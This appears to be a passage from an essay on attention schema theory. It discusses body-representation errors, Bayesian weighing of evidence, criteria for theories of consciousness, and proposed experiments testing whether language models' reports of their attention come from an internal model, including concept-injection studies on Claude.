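Errors about the size of the hand are harder to produce by suggestion. Nerves in the muscles, joints and skin signal how far each joint is bent, but no nerve signals how long a finger is. To locate a fingertip, the brain has to combine the joint angles with stored lengths. In *An implicit body representation underlying human position sense*, Longo and Haggard (2010) found a way to measure those lengths. People put a hand under a board and pointed to the places on the board directly above their fingertips and knuckles. The researchers measured the distances between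 these judgements rather than how far each one was from the truth. Misjudging the angle of the wrist makes people misplace the whole hand, but it doesn't change the distance between a knuckle and its fingertip.

| Experiment | People | Hand | Finger length | Spacing between knuckles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | Left | 28% too short | 67% too wide |
| 2 | 12 | Left, fingers pointing away | 18% too short | 64% too wide |
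| 2 | 12 | Left, turned sideways | 17% too short | 49% too wide |
| 3 | 13 | Left | 22% too short | 71% too wide |
| 3 | 13 | Right | 23% too short | 78% too wide |
| 4 | 67 | Left | 28% too short | 76% too wide |

The errors also followed finer patterns. The shortening increased from the thumb to the little finger on both hands. Errors for the index and middle fingers were correlated, as were errors for the ring and little fingers, which matches how the hand's nerves are grouped. Longo (2015) lists several later studies that found the same overall pattern.

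When the people in the first experiment were asked which picture looked most like their own hand, they chose one with about the right shape. A scientist who had only asked them to describe their hands would have concluded that they had no distorted model. Longo and Haggard found the distorted model because pointing uses it without requiring the person to describe anything.

Evidence also suggests that the body schema guides movement. Graziano and Webb note that damage to parts of the brain that seem to compute it, near the top of the parietal lobe, can make movements inaccurate. They also mention an old observation that women who wore feathered hats learned to avoid hitting the feathers on things, as though the schema had grown to include the hat.

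The illusions themselves have a weaker link to action. Later experiments found that the rubber hand illusion has little effect on basic movement control in healthy people. To explain how anyone with such a distorted model could use their hands skilfully, Longo and Haggard suggest that the brain may use a different model for movement, aim for an end point without working out where the hand starts, or correct the distorted model using vision and copies of its own commands to the muscles.

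### When an error favours a model

An error on its own shows little, because guesses, lapses of memory and careless speech cause errors too. What matters is how probable the error is under each explanation:

P(mismatch | model) / P(mismatch | rival)

A particular mismatch between reported and actual attention supports an internal model only if it is more probable when the report draws on that model than when a rival explanation is true. If both explanations make the mismatch equally probable, it is not evidence for either.

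Graziano's illustrative figure of 98% accuracy for the arm can show why the choice of rival explanation matters. Suppose Bob closes his eyes, reports fifty times whether his arm is up or down, and is right 49 times. Someone who was guessing would be wrong half the time, so Bob's one error, taken alone, is evidence against the model, with a likelihood ratio of 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.04. But each correct answer has a ratio of 0.98 / 0.5 = 1.96, and the fifty answers together favour the model by about eight trillion to one.

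Now suppose the rival explanation is that Bob's arm drives his reports directly, through a connection that fails once in a thousand times. His error is then 0.02 / 0.001 = 20 times as likely under the model as under this rival. The 49 correct answers count slightly the other way, though they are still evidence against guessing. Together, the 50 answers favour the model over the direct connection by about 8 to 1.

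However, a connection that failed 2% of the time would produce the same record as the model, and the ratio would be 1. To tell a model from an unreliable connection, an experimenter has to look at which errors Bob makes, not just how many.

In Longo and Haggard's first hand-map experiment, people's fingers pointed away from their bodies. The maps had short fingers and a wide hand, which could have come from a distorted model of the hand or from a general tendency to underestimate distances in that direction. When they turned the hand sideways, that tendency should have made the fingers seem long and the knuckles close together. The fingers still came out short and the knuckles far apart, which is much more probable if the distortion belongs to the model of the hand.

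People might also be mistaken about where their knuckles are. If they thought the knuckles were closer to the fingertips than they are, the fingers would come out shorter, but that wouldn't obviously explain why the knuckles came out so far apart.

The rubber hand is a less secure example than it once seemed. Seth, Roseboom and colleagues (2020), in *What's up with the rubber hand illusion?*, argue that people may be responding to what they think the experimenter expects. These people need not be pretending, because some people seem able to produce an expected experience without realising it. Among 353 participants, those who responded more to suggestion reported a stronger feeling that the rubber hand was their own. The felt position of the real hand also shifted by a further 0.6 centimetres for each extra point on the suggestibility scale, compared with an average shift of 1.1 centimetres.

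The same group then described the procedure to people who hadn't gone through it and asked what they would expect to feel. These people predicted the usual results, including the shift in position and the weaker effect when the brushes are out of time. If expectation alone would produce these reports, they are about as probable under the rival explanation as under a model of the body, and the ratio of the two probabilities is close to 1. Out-of-time brushing can't control for expectation, because people expect a weaker effect from it.

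In Seth and colleagues' own data, the difference between brushing in time and out of time was about the same however suggestible people were, and they don't claim to have explained the illusion away. *No specific relationship between hypnotic suggestibility and the rubber hand illusion* (Ehrsson, Fotopoulou and colleagues, 2022) rejects the link with suggestibility, and *Multisensory Integration Dominates Hypnotisability and Expectations in the Rubber Hand Illusion* (2022) argues that the combination of sight and touch matters more than expectation. Seth and colleagues stand by their criticism and want experiments that vary how well sight and touch fit together while keeping people's expectations the same.

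Researchers could run a similar check on the experiment in which people judged paper tubes as though a gaze could push them, by describing the task to new participants and asking which way they would expect the judgements to lean. Expectation is a less likely explanation there than for the rubber hand, because none of the online participants guessed what the original experiment was about. The findings also resemble those from the hand maps. Most people answered correctly when asked directly about the hand or about vision, and showed the error only in a task that didn't ask for a description.

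### Three scholars and Bob's arm

Even if errors show that a model exists, they don't show what it is a model of. Graziano imagines three scholars arguing over Bob's reports about his arm. The first concludes that Bob has a model of his right arm. The second, a sceptic, objects that an experiment could lead Bob to say his arm points left when it points right, and that Bob would probably still feel the arm if someone amputated it. The sceptic suggests that the model might be of a leg, or of somebody else's arm.

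The third scholar thinks that Bob has an invisible arm made of ghostly stuff. In this view, the ghostly arm usually moves with the physical arm, which is why Bob's reports are usually right, and it remains after an amputation.

Graziano agrees with the first scholar because Bob describes something shaped like an arm, and his description changes when his arm moves but not when his legs do. Graziano uses the same reasoning in his three tests for the source of people's claims to be conscious. The source must be able to affect neurons, roughly resemble the descriptions people give, and change when their reports change.

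The table applies the tests to attention and four other candidates. The assessments mostly follow Graziano's remarks, except that he does not apply the last two tests to blood flow.

| Candidate | Can it affect neurons? | Does it resemble the descriptions? | Does it change with the reports? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Yes | Yes, as something that seizes on an item and lets a person act on it | Yes, almost always |
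| Global workspace | Yes | Yes, as an inner theatre | Apparently |
| Integrated information | Unclear | Yes, as something rich but unified | Apparently |
| Blood flow in the brain | Probably | No | Only loosely |
| A non-physical essence | By no known mechanism | Yes | Impossible to check |

The mystic can fit the ghostly arm to everything Bob says, including his mistakes, but has no explanation of how it could influence the neurons that control Bob's speech. The non-physical essence has the same problem.

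The tests do not single out attention, since the global workspace fits the results about as well. Graziano accepts this. He thinks the workspace, attention and the integration of information are partial views of one process, which he calls the deep, selective processing of information, and that the brain's model may depict all of it. He may be right, but this makes his position harder to test. If awareness turned out to follow the workspace more closely than it follows attention, he could say the model had depicted the broader process all along.

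The tests also cover only what the model depicts, on the assumption that one exists. Attention strengthens the brain's representation of an apple, which makes the apple easier to report. Someone might therefore say "I saw the apple" whenever the apple's signal was strong enough, without representing their own attention. Their reports would still follow attention closely, so the agreement between attention and awareness does little to distinguish an attention schema from this simpler explanation. Better evidence would come from cases in which the two explanations predict different errors.

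### Does the theory fit any error?

A theory that predicts errors can still be wrong, because it need not predict every error equally. Critics could fairly object, though, that some ways of defending attention schema theory would make it impossible to disprove.

Probabilities have to add up to one, so a theory that allows many outcomes must divide its probability among them. If ten patterns of error are equally likely under a theory, each has a probability of only 0.1. If the pattern we observe has a probability of 0.8 under a rival theory, the result favours the rival by 8 to 1. If a defender makes a theory compatible with every outcome, evidence will steadily favour more specific theories that predict it well.

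Attention schema theory is specific enough for some findings to count against it.

| Finding | Why it would count against the theory | How a defender might explain it away | How to prevent that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of awareness have nothing to do with attention | A model of attention should usually follow attention | People were attending a little without showing it | Measure attention by response times, and decide beforehand how much counts |
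| Errors follow no pattern | A model should simplify in similar ways each time | Thought and speech garbled what the schema contained | Use tasks that don't depend on descriptions, as the hand maps did |
| People lose awareness of something but control their attention to it as well as before | The schema is supposed to help with control | The task was too easy to need a schema | Choose a task in which people need to keep track of their attention |
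| People who have never studied the brain correctly describe the mechanism of attention | The schema should leave out the machinery | They heard about it or made a lucky guess | Ask for details that scientists haven't yet discovered, then check them |

The last finding would be the most damaging, but almost nobody expects it, whichever theory they favour. People do notice that concentrating on one thing makes them miss another, but that is an effect of attention, not the mechanism behind it.

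The first finding depends on a standard that nobody has set. Graziano says that the thing being modeled should change with reports "almost all of the time", but not how often attention and awareness could occur without each other in ordinary life before attention stopped being a good candidate for that thing. The phantom limb adds to the difficulty, since the brain can go on using a model of an arm after the arm is gone, and a defender of the theory could use this to excuse almost any case of awareness without attention. But amputation is rare, and researchers would not call something a model of the arm if it failed to track healthy arms.

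Any real set of errors will have some pattern, so it would be hard to show that errors in reports of attention have none. Errors with the wrong pattern would be a stronger challenge to the theory. For example, if people regularly described attention as having no influence on what they remember or decide, the schema would be omitting the information most needed to control attention.

The third finding is the most useful to look for because it tests the theory's most distinctive prediction, but a defender could still explain it away. People use their hands skilfully despite having a badly distorted model of them, and the rubber hand illusion seems to have little effect on their movements, yet researchers haven't concluded that there is no body schema. By the same reasoning, another mechanism might let people control their attention to unseen things perfectly well in some tasks.

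The networks that followed a ball suggest how to limit this excuse. They depended on their square far more when noise made the attention window hard to find than when the window stood out. An experimenter could first find out which conditions make a person's attention hard to track, then predict that a loss of awareness will impair control only in those conditions. If control were equal with and without awareness in every condition, the result would be difficult to explain away.

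The predictions for the experiments on seen and unseen spots were less definite. Webb and colleagues counted both unstable attention and a lack of suppression as failures of control, and they could have counted attention that stayed on the unseen spots as well. The predictions would have been more informative if the researchers had specified in advance which failure would occur in which task.

### What would count as modelling attention?

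To work out how probable a given error is if the theory is true, a scientist has to know what an attention schema is. This is the main weakness that Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020), in *Hard Criteria for Empirical Theories of Consciousness*, find in the theory. They propose four questions for any theory of consciousness that claims support from experiments:

- Does it explain cases in which the same thing is sometimes conscious and sometimes not?
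- Does it tie consciousness to a particular kind of wiring? If so, experiments can't test it, because a network with different wiring could behave in exactly the same way.
- Does it imply that a network of a few neurons is conscious?
- Does it specify which systems other than human beings are conscious?

Attention schema theory offers an explanation for why a person sees a mask but not the shape it hides, which is that the schema represents attention to the mask but not to the shape. Experiments on seen and unseen spots also compare conscious with unconscious perception. Body illusions don't, because people are conscious throughout and only the content of their experience changes. Doerig and colleagues therefore say that the rubber hand illusion shows a change in how people represent their bodies, but not in consciousness itself. Body illusions are a good precedent for using errors to find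 an internal model, but not for deciding whether that model explains awareness.

The theory also meets the criterion on wiring, because it is about what the brain represents, not how its neurons connect. The last two questions together cause a problem. Doerig and colleagues find no clear account of what counts as modelling attention, so researchers can't use the theory to tell which other systems do it. If they use a simple definition, such as having a map of where processing is strongest, then very small networks qualify. The network that Wilterson and Graziano trained to follow a ball had a grid showing exactly where its attention window was, and few people would say that it was conscious of the ball.

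A defender can answer that an attention schema has to represent what attention is, as well as where it is directed. Doerig and colleagues accept that this would probably require a fairly complex system, which would rule out the smallest networks. But nobody has specified this extra content precisely enough for an experimenter to look for it.

Doerig and colleagues think this problem is common. When a theory identifies consciousness with a precise mechanism, critics can build a tiny system that has it, and when the mechanism is vague, the theory makes few detailed predictions. Doerig and colleagues don't recommend giving up on theories that fail one of their tests. Critics of the tests have objected that most aren't neutral, because they compare systems by what they do and not by how they work. Even if that objection is right, a theory about mechanisms still has to define the mechanism it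 means.

Graziano could accept that a network with a crude map has a crude attention schema. As an illusionist, he has to explain only what a system claims, and a network with only a map would have no basis for claiming an inner experience. Neither would his imagined machine that can only say "Over here! Over there!" Graziano would then need to specify what else a model must contain before a system that can talk would claim to be aware. An experimenter could use that specification to predict which false claims a system should and should not make, and a report whose false claims didn't match the prediction would count against the theory.

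## Which mismatch between a network's reports and its processing would support a schema?

Experimenters can alter one of an artificial network's internal states and run it again on the same input. This is close to shifting Bob's attention from an apple to a hamburger by changing his brain directly while everything he sees stays the same, which nobody can do.

Suppose a network reads a list of eight words and answers questions about them. Experimenters determine its focus by measuring how much each word influences the answer, then ask the network which word it focused on. A wrong report supports an attention schema only if a schema makes that error more likely than other explanations do.

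### Four explanations and five tests

The network might be naming words at random, in which case its reports would be unrelated to its focus and correct about one time in eight.

A network that inferred its focus from the text would do much better. If the question is about animals and only one word on the list names an animal, the network can report that it is focusing on "otter" without any access to its internal states. Anyone who read the same list and question could give the same report.

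In a direct readout, the state that gives "otter" its influence also produces the report, with no separate model in between. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes a simple case. An internal state of a network is a list of numbers, and its norm measures their overall size. A rule could make the network print "my activations were altered" whenever a norm passed some threshold. The rule might detect tampering reliably, but it wouldn't monitor the state as such. The paper compares this kind of detector to a metal strip that bends with the temperature, since saying that the strip represents temperature adds little.

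A schema would be a state, separate from the network's focus, that represents that focus in less detail. The network would use the schema both to steer its focus and to answer questions about that focus.

Singh and colleagues argue that introspection, in the strong sense, requires privileged access and second-order computation. Privileged access means that the report depends on something the input alone doesn't reveal. Second-order computation means that the report comes from a representation of the network's own representations. An ordinary computer program uses the values in its memory, but some programs can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. Direct readout is like the ordinary program because it has privileged access but not second-order computation. An attention schema would need both, and would also have to help control attention.

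The four explanations predict different results on five tests.

| Test | Random error | Inference from text | Direct readout | Simplified model used for control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do reports change when experimenters shift the focus and leave the text unchanged? | Only by chance | Only by chance | Yes | Yes, unless the model misses the shift |
| Do errors repeat in a simple pattern, such as a split focus reported as single? | No | Possibly, but the pattern follows the text | Only if the readout loses detail | Yes, and the pattern follows the focus |
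| Do the same errors appear when the network corrects its focus? | No | No, unless it also steers by the text | No | Yes |
| Does disrupting the suspected model harm reports and control together but leave basic attention working? | No | No | No | Yes |
| Do missed foci outnumber invented ones? | Depends how often it claims a focus | Depends on the text | Depends on its threshold | Probably, but not necessarily |

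### Shifting the focus

Suppose experimenters alter the network's internal states so that "lamp" influences the answer instead of "otter", without changing the list or the question. A network that infers its focus from the text should give the same report as before. One that names words at random will sometimes say "lamp", but no more often than it did before the change.

If a network's report is a direct readout, artificially shifting its attention should change the report, because the shift changes the state that produces it. If the report comes from a schema, it should usually change too. But the shift might fail to update the schema, much as Graziano and Webb suppose that a faint image fails to update a person's, and the network would then report "otter" while using "lamp". A network that infers its reports from the text would show the same mismatch. Experimenters can try to tell a schema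 from inference by making the shift stronger and checking whether the reports begin to follow it.

If the alteration made everything to do with lamps more prominent, the network might say "lamp" in reply to any question. To rule this out, experimenters should ask it something unrelated under the same alteration. They also need to know how accurately the network's internal states can be predicted from the text alone. Singh and colleagues check this by training simple classifiers on the input alone. If a classifier predicts those states as accurately as the network reports them, the network's success is no evidence of privileged access.

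### Errors in reports and errors in control

Suppose experimenters split the focus so that the second and seventh words each have 42% of the influence, as in the earlier example of eight positions. Random reports will scatter over the list, but a schema that keeps only the centre and spread will put the focus between the fourth and fifth words. If the experimenters then move the two foci to the first and fourth words, the reported focus should move to about the third.

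People often write about attention as if it had one target, so a network that has learned from their writing may report a single focus whatever its processing is like. Reporting one focus instead of two is therefore weak evidence for a schema. The location of the reported focus is more informative, because a network that is guessing from text should name a word that the question makes prominent rather than an irrelevant word that lies between the two it is using.

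A direct readout should normally name both words, or the stronger one. But the connection from the focus to speech might be so narrow that it passes on only an average, and the reports would then show the same error that a schema would produce.

How the network controls its attention can help distinguish a schema from a narrow readout. Suppose the question changes and the network now needs the fourth word. If a schema puts the centre of the focus at 4.5, the network will barely adjust and will keep using the second and seventh words, because the schema's error affects control as well as description. A narrow readout distorts only the description, so the network should still move its focus all the way to the fourth word.

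Random reports won't match errors in controlling attention except by coincidence. Inferred reports shouldn't either, unless the network acts on a guess it has written down. Many language models write notes before they answer, so a network could wrongly write "I am focusing on the lamp" and then steer its attention according to that note. Experimenters can rule this out by giving the network no chance to write between the shift of attention and the test.

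Hard trials may also make both reports and control worse for unrelated reasons, so experimenters should check that the two kinds of error agree in size and direction, not just that they become more common together. If the network reports its focus as two words to the left of its actual position, and then has to move right, it should overshoot by two words.

Experimenters won't know beforehand how a schema simplifies attention. One schema might keep the centre of attention and another only the strongest focus. Experimenters can work out the rule for this simplification from half of the trials and use it to predict the other half, including errors in controlling attention. *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness* makes the general point that observations support a proposed mechanism more when they weren't used to design it, and more still when it predicted them and its rivals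 didn't.

### Disrupting the suspected model

Liu and colleagues use attention schema theory's prediction that a system without a schema can still attend, but controls its attention less well. So if experimenters find an internal state that looks like a schema and scramble it, some words should still influence the network's answers more than others, and a striking word should still capture its focus. But the network should get worse at bringing its focus back afterwards and at reporting where it is.

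None of the other explanations predicts this combination. Scrambling could not make random reports less accurate. A network that infers its focus from the text could still do so, and its reports should be as good as before. If the network reads out its focus directly, scrambling the focus would damage both attention and the reports, while scrambling the connection to speech would damage the reports but not the control of attention.

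Liu and colleagues also draw on the idea that people use the same machinery to model their own attention and other people's. If that holds for networks, scrambling a schema should make the network worse at working out what another agent is attending to. There would be no reason to expect this if the scrambled part were only a direct readout of the network's own focus.

Any scrambling can do general damage, so experimenters should compare it with an equally large disturbance of other states. They should also check that the network still has the information it needs, because a network that can no longer tell the words apart will control its focus badly for that trivial reason. *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness* calls for the same check in experiments on people, who usually have less information about things they are unaware of.

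One of the fairest comparisons comes from a study of GY, a patient with blindsight. Persaud and colleagues made the images in his normal visual field much fainter, until he identified them about as well (76% correct) as those in his blind field (79%). He still reported seeing them on 43% of trials in the normal field and only 3% in the blind one. His bets also distinguished his right answers from his wrong ones better in the normal field. Experimenters could test a network in a similar way. After scrambling the suspected schema, they could make the words easier to identify until the network identifies them as well as it did before, and then test whether its control of attention is still worse.

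Showing that basic attention survives is also hard. In another of the experiments, people linked a pattern's orientation to its location even when a mask hid the pattern. The link slowed their responses by 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 8.6 milliseconds when the mask was ineffective. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the two effects could still differ in size. Experimenters who want to claim that a network's basic attention is intact should decide in advance how large a loss would count as damage.

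### Missed and invented foci

Graziano and Webb expect people to attend to things without being aware of them more often than they claim awareness of things they aren't attending to. This asymmetry is weak evidence that a network has a schema, because a network that guesses can show it too.

Suppose two of the eight words are in focus and the network reports whether each word is in focus. If it answers yes at random with probability q, then on average it misses 2(1 − q) foci and falsely reports 6q. The two are equal when q is 0.25. On average, the network misses more foci than it falsely reports when q is lower, and fewer when q is higher.

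A network that infers its focus will tend to falsely report focusing on words that the question makes prominent, and to miss any focus that the experimenters have created elsewhere. Which error is more common depends on the text. If the network reads its focus directly, which error is more common depends on how much influence a word needs before the network mentions it. A schema also has such a threshold, and it produces the expected asymmetry between the two errors only if the threshold is strict.

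The test is a little more useful if experimenters check which foci the network misses. Random guessing should miss strong and weak foci equally often, whereas a readout or a schema should mostly miss weak ones. This still doesn't distinguish a readout from a schema, so the test should count for much less than those that involve control.

### Talk of a mental spotlight

A language model might say that its attention is like a beam of light moving over the words, or that it has an intangible inner sense of them. Attention schema theory predicts that people will misdescribe their attention in these ways. Such statements don't show that a language model has a schema, because it learned from text in which people describe attention this way and would repeat those descriptions with or without a schema. A network with no attention mechanism would probably say much the same if it had learned from the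 same text.

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. The description listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and included reading the poem aloud several times, which the network had no means of doing. Comșa and Shanahan conclude that the most plausible explanation of the whole account is mimicry of how human writers describe their work.

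Researchers could try to remove all talk of minds from a network's training text. If the network then learned to describe its focus and still called it an intangible grasp of things, that would be much better evidence for the theory. But removing all of it would be hard, because people use words like "see" and "grasp" to mean understanding when they write about almost any subject.

Errors about where the focus is are stronger evidence. Human writing doesn't describe which of eight words this network is using at a given moment, especially after an experimenter has moved its focus. If the network reports using the fourth word whenever it is using the second and seventh, it can't have copied that mistake from human writing.

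Comșa and Shanahan also look for a way around imitation. They asked Gemini Pro 1.0 about its sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choice is and that has no counterpart in people. When the temperature was set low, the network estimated that it was low, citing the consistency and limited creativity of its recent answers. They count this as a minimal case of introspection, because the setting helped to cause the report. But the setting influenced the report through text the network had already written, and anyone could have reached the same conclusion by reading that text, so when looking for a schema, the report counts as inference from text.

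### Perfectly accurate reports

If a network always reports its focus correctly, its reports aren't random, but it may still lack access to its internal states. When experimenters give it an ordinary list and question, it may infer its focus from the text. If its reports stay correct after experimenters shift its focus without changing the text, it must have some access, but a direct readout explains that as well as a schema does.

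A run of correct answers is also only limited evidence against a schema. A schema that gave the right answer 98% of the time, the figure Graziano imagines for Bob's arm, would produce a hundred correct answers in a row about 13% of the time. A perfect run is therefore only about 7.5 times as likely from a readout that never fails as from such a schema.

Accuracy is more informative where a simplified model ought to fail. If the network reports that two words each have 42% of the influence, and correctly reports the small percentages for the other six, it isn't relying on a model that keeps only the centre and spread of attention. Accuracy about details that make no difference to control would be strong evidence against any simplified schema.

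It wouldn't exclude an exact internal model, though. To find out whether a separate model exists, experimenters would still have to disrupt it.

Correct statements about the mechanism are even weaker evidence. A language model's report that its attention multiplies queries by keys is correct, but the model could have learned this from a textbook.

### An invented example: seven trials out of ten

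An example with invented numbers illustrates how much one test can show. Experimenters run ten independent trials, each time shifting the network's focus to a new word without changing the text. A report follows the shift if it names that word. Suppose reports follow 70% of the time if the network has internal access to its focus, and 10% of the time if it infers its focus from the text, because it will sometimes name the right word by luck. In the experiment, seven of the ten reports follow.

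Each report that follows is 0.7 / 0.1 = 7 times as likely given internal access. Each that doesn't is 0.3 / 0.9 = 1/3 as likely. The ratio for all ten is

7⁷ × (1/3)³ ≈ 30,500

The result favours internal access over inference from text by about 30,500 to 1. Someone who had thought inference a hundred times more probable beforehand should now favour access by about 305 to 1. The result also counts against random naming, by about 7,000 to 1 if random naming picks the new word one time in eight.

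These figures depend on the trials being independent. If the experimenters had used the same list and the same shift ten times, any quirk of that list would affect every trial, and the ten results might provide little more evidence than one.

The result doesn't help decide between a direct readout and a schema. Both give the network internal access, and if both predict that reports will follow the network's processing 70% of the time, every trial has a likelihood ratio of 1, so even 700 successes in 1,000 trials wouldn't favor either one.

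To test whether a network relies on a schema or reads out its focus directly, experimenters can alter the suspected schema and leave the focus alone. Suppose the focus is on the second word, and they change the schema to represent a focus on the seventh. In one run they ask the network where its focus is, and in another they tell it to move its focus to the eighth word. If the network relies on the schema, it will report the seventh word. It will also move its focus only one place, from the second word to the third, because the schema puts the eighth word one place away. If it reads out its focus directly, it should report the second word and move its focus six places to the eighth.

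Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a schema would produce both mistakes in 60% of such trials and a direct readout in 10%, since altering one state sometimes disturbs others. If both mistakes appear in six trials out of ten, the ratio is

6⁶ × (4/9)⁴ ≈ 1,800

in favour of the schema. The experimenters would have to measure the focus immediately after the alteration. A network that steers by a false schema will soon move its focus, and they could then no longer say that they had changed the schema alone.

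### AST-1 and the proposal to disturb a self-model

In 2023, Butlin, Long and colleagues listed 14 properties that, according to several scientific theories, would count towards an AI system being conscious. As *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) summarises, they concluded that no AI system of the time was conscious, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one with these properties.

The indicator from attention schema theory, AST-1, is "a predictive model representing and enabling control over the current state of attention". Showing that a network has such a model would require evidence that an internal state represents the network's focus, that the network uses that state to steer its focus, and that the state is predictive.

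The five tests cover representation and control but reveal little about prediction. A state that changes only after the focus moves may just be a record of the focus. To test prediction, experimenters could warn the network that a distracting word is about to appear. A predictive model should represent the distraction before the focus moves, and the network should partly adjust for it.

AST-1 includes no condition on reports. A network that cannot produce language could satisfy it, and so could one whose model of its attention is exact. Finding AST-1 in a chatbot would therefore not show that the chatbot's statements about awareness come from its model of attention.

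In *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), Butlin, Long and colleagues use indicators to raise or lower the probability that a system is conscious, not as proof. How much the indicator AST-1 should raise that probability depends on how likely attention schema theory is to be true.

Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues, in *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness* (2026), propose an experiment linking a network's internal model to its reports. Researchers would use tools for interpreting the network's internal states to look for a variable that seems to represent its own attention, then disturb that variable, for instance by adding a chosen pattern to the network's activity or deleting a component. If what the network prioritises and what it reports both shift in the predicted way, Normandale and colleagues would conclude that the reports refer to something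 inside the network. Otherwise the network may only be producing the kind of self-description common in its training text.

This test would be a good way to rule out inference from text, but a network with a direct readout could pass it. If the researchers disturbed the focus itself, mistaking it for a model of the focus, the network's priorities would shift and its reports would follow. Similarly, strengthening everything to do with lamps would make a network both use the word "lamp" more and mention it more. To show that they had found a schema, the researchers would need the dissociation in the invented example, where the report changes while the focus is still where it was, and the network then corrects its focus wrongly.

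Normandale and colleagues describe their proposal as the first workable test for consciousness that avoids the problems of self-report. That seems too strong, since reports are half of what the test measures. They also say that modelling one's own attention may not be sufficient for subjective experience, so a positive result would be evidence about the source of a network's reports but would not settle whether the network has subjective experience.

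The variable might also track something that merely accompanies the focus. Singh and colleagues recommend looking for cases in which one occurs without the other. If a suspected schema responds to the size of an internal state, for example, experimenters can make a state large without letting it influence the answer, and see whether the schema follows size or influence. They also suggest testing whether the variable generalises. A state that tracks the network's focus on a list of words should do something similar when the network reads a story, unless there is reason to think it represents only lists.

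### What would the model represent in a network with many heads?

All of this assumes that experimenters can tell where a network's attention is focused, which is harder in a transformer than in a game with one attention window. A transformer with 40 layers of 40 heads has 1,600 heads, and each can attend to different tokens. When it processes the last token of a 1,000-token text, the heads produce 1.6 million attention weights for that step alone.

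Researchers could mean several things by the network's focus.

| Meaning of "focus" | How to measure it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights of one head | Record them | The other heads may be using different tokens |
| The average weights of all heads | Record them and take the mean | A token with a large weight may make no difference to the answer |
| The influence of each token on the answer | Alter the token's internal state and see whether the answer changes | If two tokens carry the same information, altering either one may change nothing |
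| What the network prioritises over a longer task | Track influence across many steps | A brief change of focus may disappear in the total |

Whether a network's report of its attention is correct can depend on how attention is measured. Suppose that half of the heads put most of their weight on the second word of the list and half on the seventh, but the heads focused on the seventh word have no effect on the answer. Attention is then split between the two words if we measure it by average weights, but focused on the second word if we measure it by influence on the answer. If the network says that it is focusing on the second word, its report is simplified by the first measure and correct by the other.

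Influence on the network's answer is the measure closest to attention in Graziano's sense. Experimenters should choose their measure before they see the reports, because they could make almost any report look like an error by picking from several measures afterward.

A useful schema would leave out nearly all of the 1.6 million weights. Normandale and colleagues suggest that it should encode what the system is prioritising, how those priorities change over time, what they imply for later processing, and how to use this information for control. For the network with the list, the schema might contain only a few facts, none about individual heads: the second word currently matters most, a new question will probably shift the focus, and the answer will depend on the second word unless something changes.

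The schema might represent whole patterns of attention rather than places. In Saxena and colleagues' module, a single codebook entry stands for a whole pattern of attention scores. By analogy, a network might track whether it is comparing two words, copying one or searching the list, because each calls for a different adjustment. Its typical error would then be to confuse similar patterns, and a test of only which word it was focusing on would miss this.

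It is also unclear what would control attention in a transformer, which has no obvious controller separate from its attention. Each layer computes its queries and keys from the results of the previous layer, so a state in an early layer can steer the heads in later ones, and a schema could work this way within a single step. Over many steps, the network can also steer itself by writing text and attending to it afterwards. This may reduce its need for an internal model, much as an easily visible window did for Piefke and colleagues' agent. Experimenters would therefore do best to look for a schema in tasks where the network can't write down what it is doing and can't easily work out its focus from the input.

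The prediction that a network will report a split focus as single is only one example of how a schema might simplify attention. A network whose 1,600 heads routinely use several words at once would lose a lot by modelling them as one, so a useful schema for it would probably represent several foci and simplify something else. Experimenters would have to work out from the network's tasks which distinctions its schema could leave out, and the resulting errors may be ones that people never make.

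## What have tests of language models' self-reports found so far?

Researchers have altered the internal states of language models and asked the models about the result, but rarely about their focus. Most of the questions are about whether something inside the model has changed, which internal component it is using, or how it weighs its options. These experiments mainly test whether a model's reports follow an internal change when the text stays the same. They provide much less evidence about whether a model's errors in describing itself match its errors in controlling itself, which would better distinguish a schema from a direct readout.

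### Injecting a concept

Much of this work builds on a method that Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, applied to Claude, the language model made by the AI company Anthropic. Lindsey recorded Claude's internal activity after it read "Tell me about" and a word such as "ocean", then subtracted its average activity for other words to get a list of numbers that represents the concept. In a separate prompt, Lindsey told Claude that a researcher might inject a "thought" and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. Lindsey added the numbers to Claude's activity while it answered.

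A trial counted as a success if the model said that it detected an injected thought, without having mentioned the concept yet, and then named the concept correctly. With the best layer and strength of injection, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released Claude models claimed to detect one.

Lindsey counts a model's description of its internal state as introspective awareness if it meets four criteria:

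- The description is accurate.
- It depends causally on the state it describes.
- That influence is internal, so the model isn't simply reading its own earlier output.
- The description comes from a representation of the state, and doesn't merely translate the state into words.

The requirements of accuracy, causal dependence and internality together exclude random naming and inference from text. Only the requirement for a separate representation would exclude a direct readout, and Lindsey claims only indirect evidence for it. A model with an artificially strong signal for "love" might say "I am thinking about love" just because the signal makes the word more likely. But Lindsey argues that to answer "yes" when asked about unexpected thoughts, the model must first register that something unusual is going on.

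In one failed trial, Lindsey injected the concept "ocean" and the model denied detecting any thought, but then remarked that the ocean was calm. The concept influenced what the model said even though the model denied it was there. This is a little like a person whose attention goes to something they say they didn't see. The model also failed to detect some concepts at strengths where it detected others.

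Claude Opus 4.1 missed about 80% of injected thoughts and never reported one that wasn't there, which looks like the asymmetry that Graziano and Webb expect in people. But Lindsey also tested versions of the Claude models that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusing requests, and some of these often reported thoughts that weren't there. These versions share their initial training with the standard models, so the balance between misses and false reports seems to depend heavily on how readily later training leads a model to answer yes. That balance is therefore weak evidence about whether a model has an attention schema.

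In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's internal activity before that word, the model accepted the word as its own. The text was the same in both cases, so the model's report depended on its internal activity, and the injection explains why the report was wrong.

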